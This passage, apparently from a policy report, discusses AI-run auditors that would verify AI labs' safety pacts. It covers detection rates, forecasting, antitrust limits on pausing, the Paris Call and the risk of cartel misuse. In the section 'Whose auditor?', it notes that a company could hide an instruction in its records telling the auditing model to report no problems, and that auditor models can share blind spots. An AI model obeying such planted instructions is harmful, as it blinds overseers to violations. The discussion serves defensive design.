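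Rivals have already tried some milder forms of checking. In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also share some safety information, although few details of how are public. These cases are evidence that competitors can cooperate on safety, but they don't test the difficult task of examining the private records of a company that has something to hide. Forethought's team didn't build a prototype of its auditor, and expects the most useful versions to be technically difficult to build.

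Researchers could first test an AI auditor without involving a rival. They could copy one company's records and plant breaches in some of the copies, as DARPA planted flaws in open-source programs. The share of breaches the auditor found, and how often it accused the company over a clean copy, would give estimates of *p* and *q*, though a company with its own AI might hide a breach better than the researchers did. Financial and legal audits would be a sensible next step, because a mistake there costs money rather than starting an arms race.

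### Whose auditor?

An auditor that both sides rely on is worth attacking. A could hide an instruction in its records for the model to report no problems. B could try to steal A's secrets from the auditor, or secretly influence the company that built it.

One remedy is for each side to bring its own auditor. Suppose each auditor catches half of all cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of honest companies, and their mistakes are independent. If one accusation is enough to trigger the penalty, together they catch 75% of cheats and wrongly accuse about 10% of honest companies. With a penalty of 4 points, that easily deters cheating. If both must accuse a company before it is penalised, they catch 25% of cheats and wrongly penalise 0.25% of honest companies. The difference is 24.75 percentage points, just short of the 25 needed to deter cheating.

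The choice between these rules also affects how much power each side has over the other. If one accusation is enough, B can build an auditor that accuses A whenever B wants A penalised. If both must agree, A's own auditor can block every accusation against A. A third auditor from a country that both sides accept as neutral could break the tie.

Like Drexler's AI critics, two auditors that run on similar models may share blind spots. Running several older models beside the newest one, and having people investigate whenever the models disagree, would help somewhat. Older models are less likely to be capable of a scheme of their own, but they are also worse at spotting a clever forgery.

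### Forecasts that both sides believe

Rivals may disagree about whether racing is dangerous at all, even before they worry about cheating. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI forecasters with a strong track record could bring rivals' expectations closer together.

Suppose the 4 points for racing alone leave out accidents, and an accident would lose the company 20 points. If racing alone adds 1% to the chance of an accident, its expected value is 3.8 points, which is still more than the 3 points for being cautious together. If it adds 10%, the expected value is only 2 points, and a company does better to be cautious as long as its rival is. The two choices are equal at 5%. A forecast of this risk that both companies trusted could therefore change what they do without any inspector or penalty.

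AI forecasters have improved quickly. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

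It's unclear how much of this skill carries over to rare disasters. Forecasters in the contest learn within months where they went wrong. To tell a 1% risk of an accident from a 10% risk by experience, people would have to watch many similar races. If the true risk were 10%, there would be only about a 4% chance of getting through 30 races without an accident, so 30 races without one would be good evidence for the lower figure, but nobody will get to watch 30 races to build superintelligence.

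Forecasters can still build a track record on the steps that might lead to a disaster. For example, they could predict whether any model will pass a certain test of hacking ability by June, or whether outsiders will defeat a new safeguard within a month. Good forecasts could help rivals decide when to begin a pause. Predicting whether dangerous abilities will lead to a catastrophe would still depend on judgement, and a company that dislikes the forecast could easily object that the forecaster has no record on such questions.

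### When a slowdown breaks the law

In a June 2026 essay on AI that designs its own successors, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

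Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American companies might break the law by agreeing to pause AI development. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without doing so, and a pause is an agreement not to develop and release products.

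Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

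Much depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three ways to set this up:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
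| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement | Small, since rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate | Larger, if the auditor is good |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with one another | High | Potentially the largest |

A confidential AI auditor would belong in the middle row. Landlords also signed up separately with RealPage, which served their competitors, and they were sued anyway. With the auditor, one company's failed test would stop another company's product, so a court might still see a coordinated restraint.

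A better auditor could even increase the legal risk. The compliance condition requires reliable detection and a real penalty, but Felstead points out that verification and consequences for cheating are among the features that would help prove in court that an agreement exists.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements.

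The plaintiffs may well lose, because friendly replies to an essay are very different from a contract. But the case makes it riskier for companies even to discuss a pause. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one.

The government has shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while lobbying for new rules, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration similarly suspects the companies of trying to shut out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators, however, sought to add an exemption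 to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause could save the leading companies billions of dollars while customers keep paying for last year's models. Rivals might sign the same agreement whether they were pausing for safety or for profit. An auditor that confirmed everyone's compliance couldn't tell which, so someone has to judge whether the public gains.

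Companies may already have some room to cooperate. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that several existing legal routes offer them different degrees of protection. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The law could also provide the penalty that makes compliance worthwhile. AI would then only need to help a regulator with inspections. But an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese company, and Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass such a law.

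### The same tools in the wrong hands

Two firms that secretly fix prices can each gain by quietly offering discounts. A confidential auditor could detect this by checking both firms' sales records. The compliance condition is the same for these firms as for companies that have agreed to be cautious, so a tool that helps sustain a safety pact could also help sustain a cartel. People plotting a coup could use one to find out whether a fellow plotter was talking to the police.

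Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that coordination tools could help small groups take and keep power. They also worry about tools that make promises binding, because a threat is a kind of promise. A state that could prove it would carry out a threat automatically could extort concessions from its neighbours, who would then want the same ability. Binding promises could also commit humanity to choices it later regrets.

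Forethought's researchers reply that the benefits are very large, and that somebody will build these tools anyway, with less thought about abuse. The second point is a good reason to influence how the tools work, but a weaker reason to make them arrive sooner. The researchers also concede that they don't yet know which versions would do more good than harm.

The auditor's operator could separate good uses from bad ones by refusing to check any agreement that the parties hadn't published. AI companies can announce a safety agreement while keeping their technical secrets, whereas a cartel has to hide that its agreement exists. Criminals could still run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, but they would have to trust whoever set it up and couldn't go to court if they were cheated.

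### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The declaration remained open to endorsements afterwards, and published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave an early list of six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

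The signatories promise to develop common methods for testing advanced models and to publish results that aren't sensitive. Developers also commit to having ways to shut down the models they control, including during training. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, which could help reveal what an auditor misses, such as a secret data centre.

The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list. But the declaration sets no common limit on what developers may build, so an AI auditor has no such limit to check. It also names no penalty for breaking a promise, so *F* is zero in the compliance condition and even perfect detection wouldn't make compliance worthwhile. Developers agree to support outside testing only "where appropriate",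 which makes it easy for them to refuse.

The most important gap is that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. AI could compare test results from different countries and sort thousands of incident reports for the governments that did sign, but it can't make the others join.

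### Information or will

Some critics think the real obstacle to a slowdown is that the main rivals don't want one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the race can't slow down and describes Anthropic's proposal as extremely complex arms control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the US government's AI plan, which calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win the race, and better inspection tools won't persuade a government with that aim to slow down.

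However, what rivals want depends partly on what they can check. In 2023 an open letter called on every AI company to pause large training projects for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Some may not have intended to pause anyway, but without a way to verify a pause, nobody could tell which companies were unwilling and which only distrusted the others.

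The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably pause. The offer requires little of Anthropic while nobody can meet the condition, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if its rivals really stopped. A working auditor would test the offer, because once rivals could prove they had paused, Anthropic would have to pause too or find another excuse.
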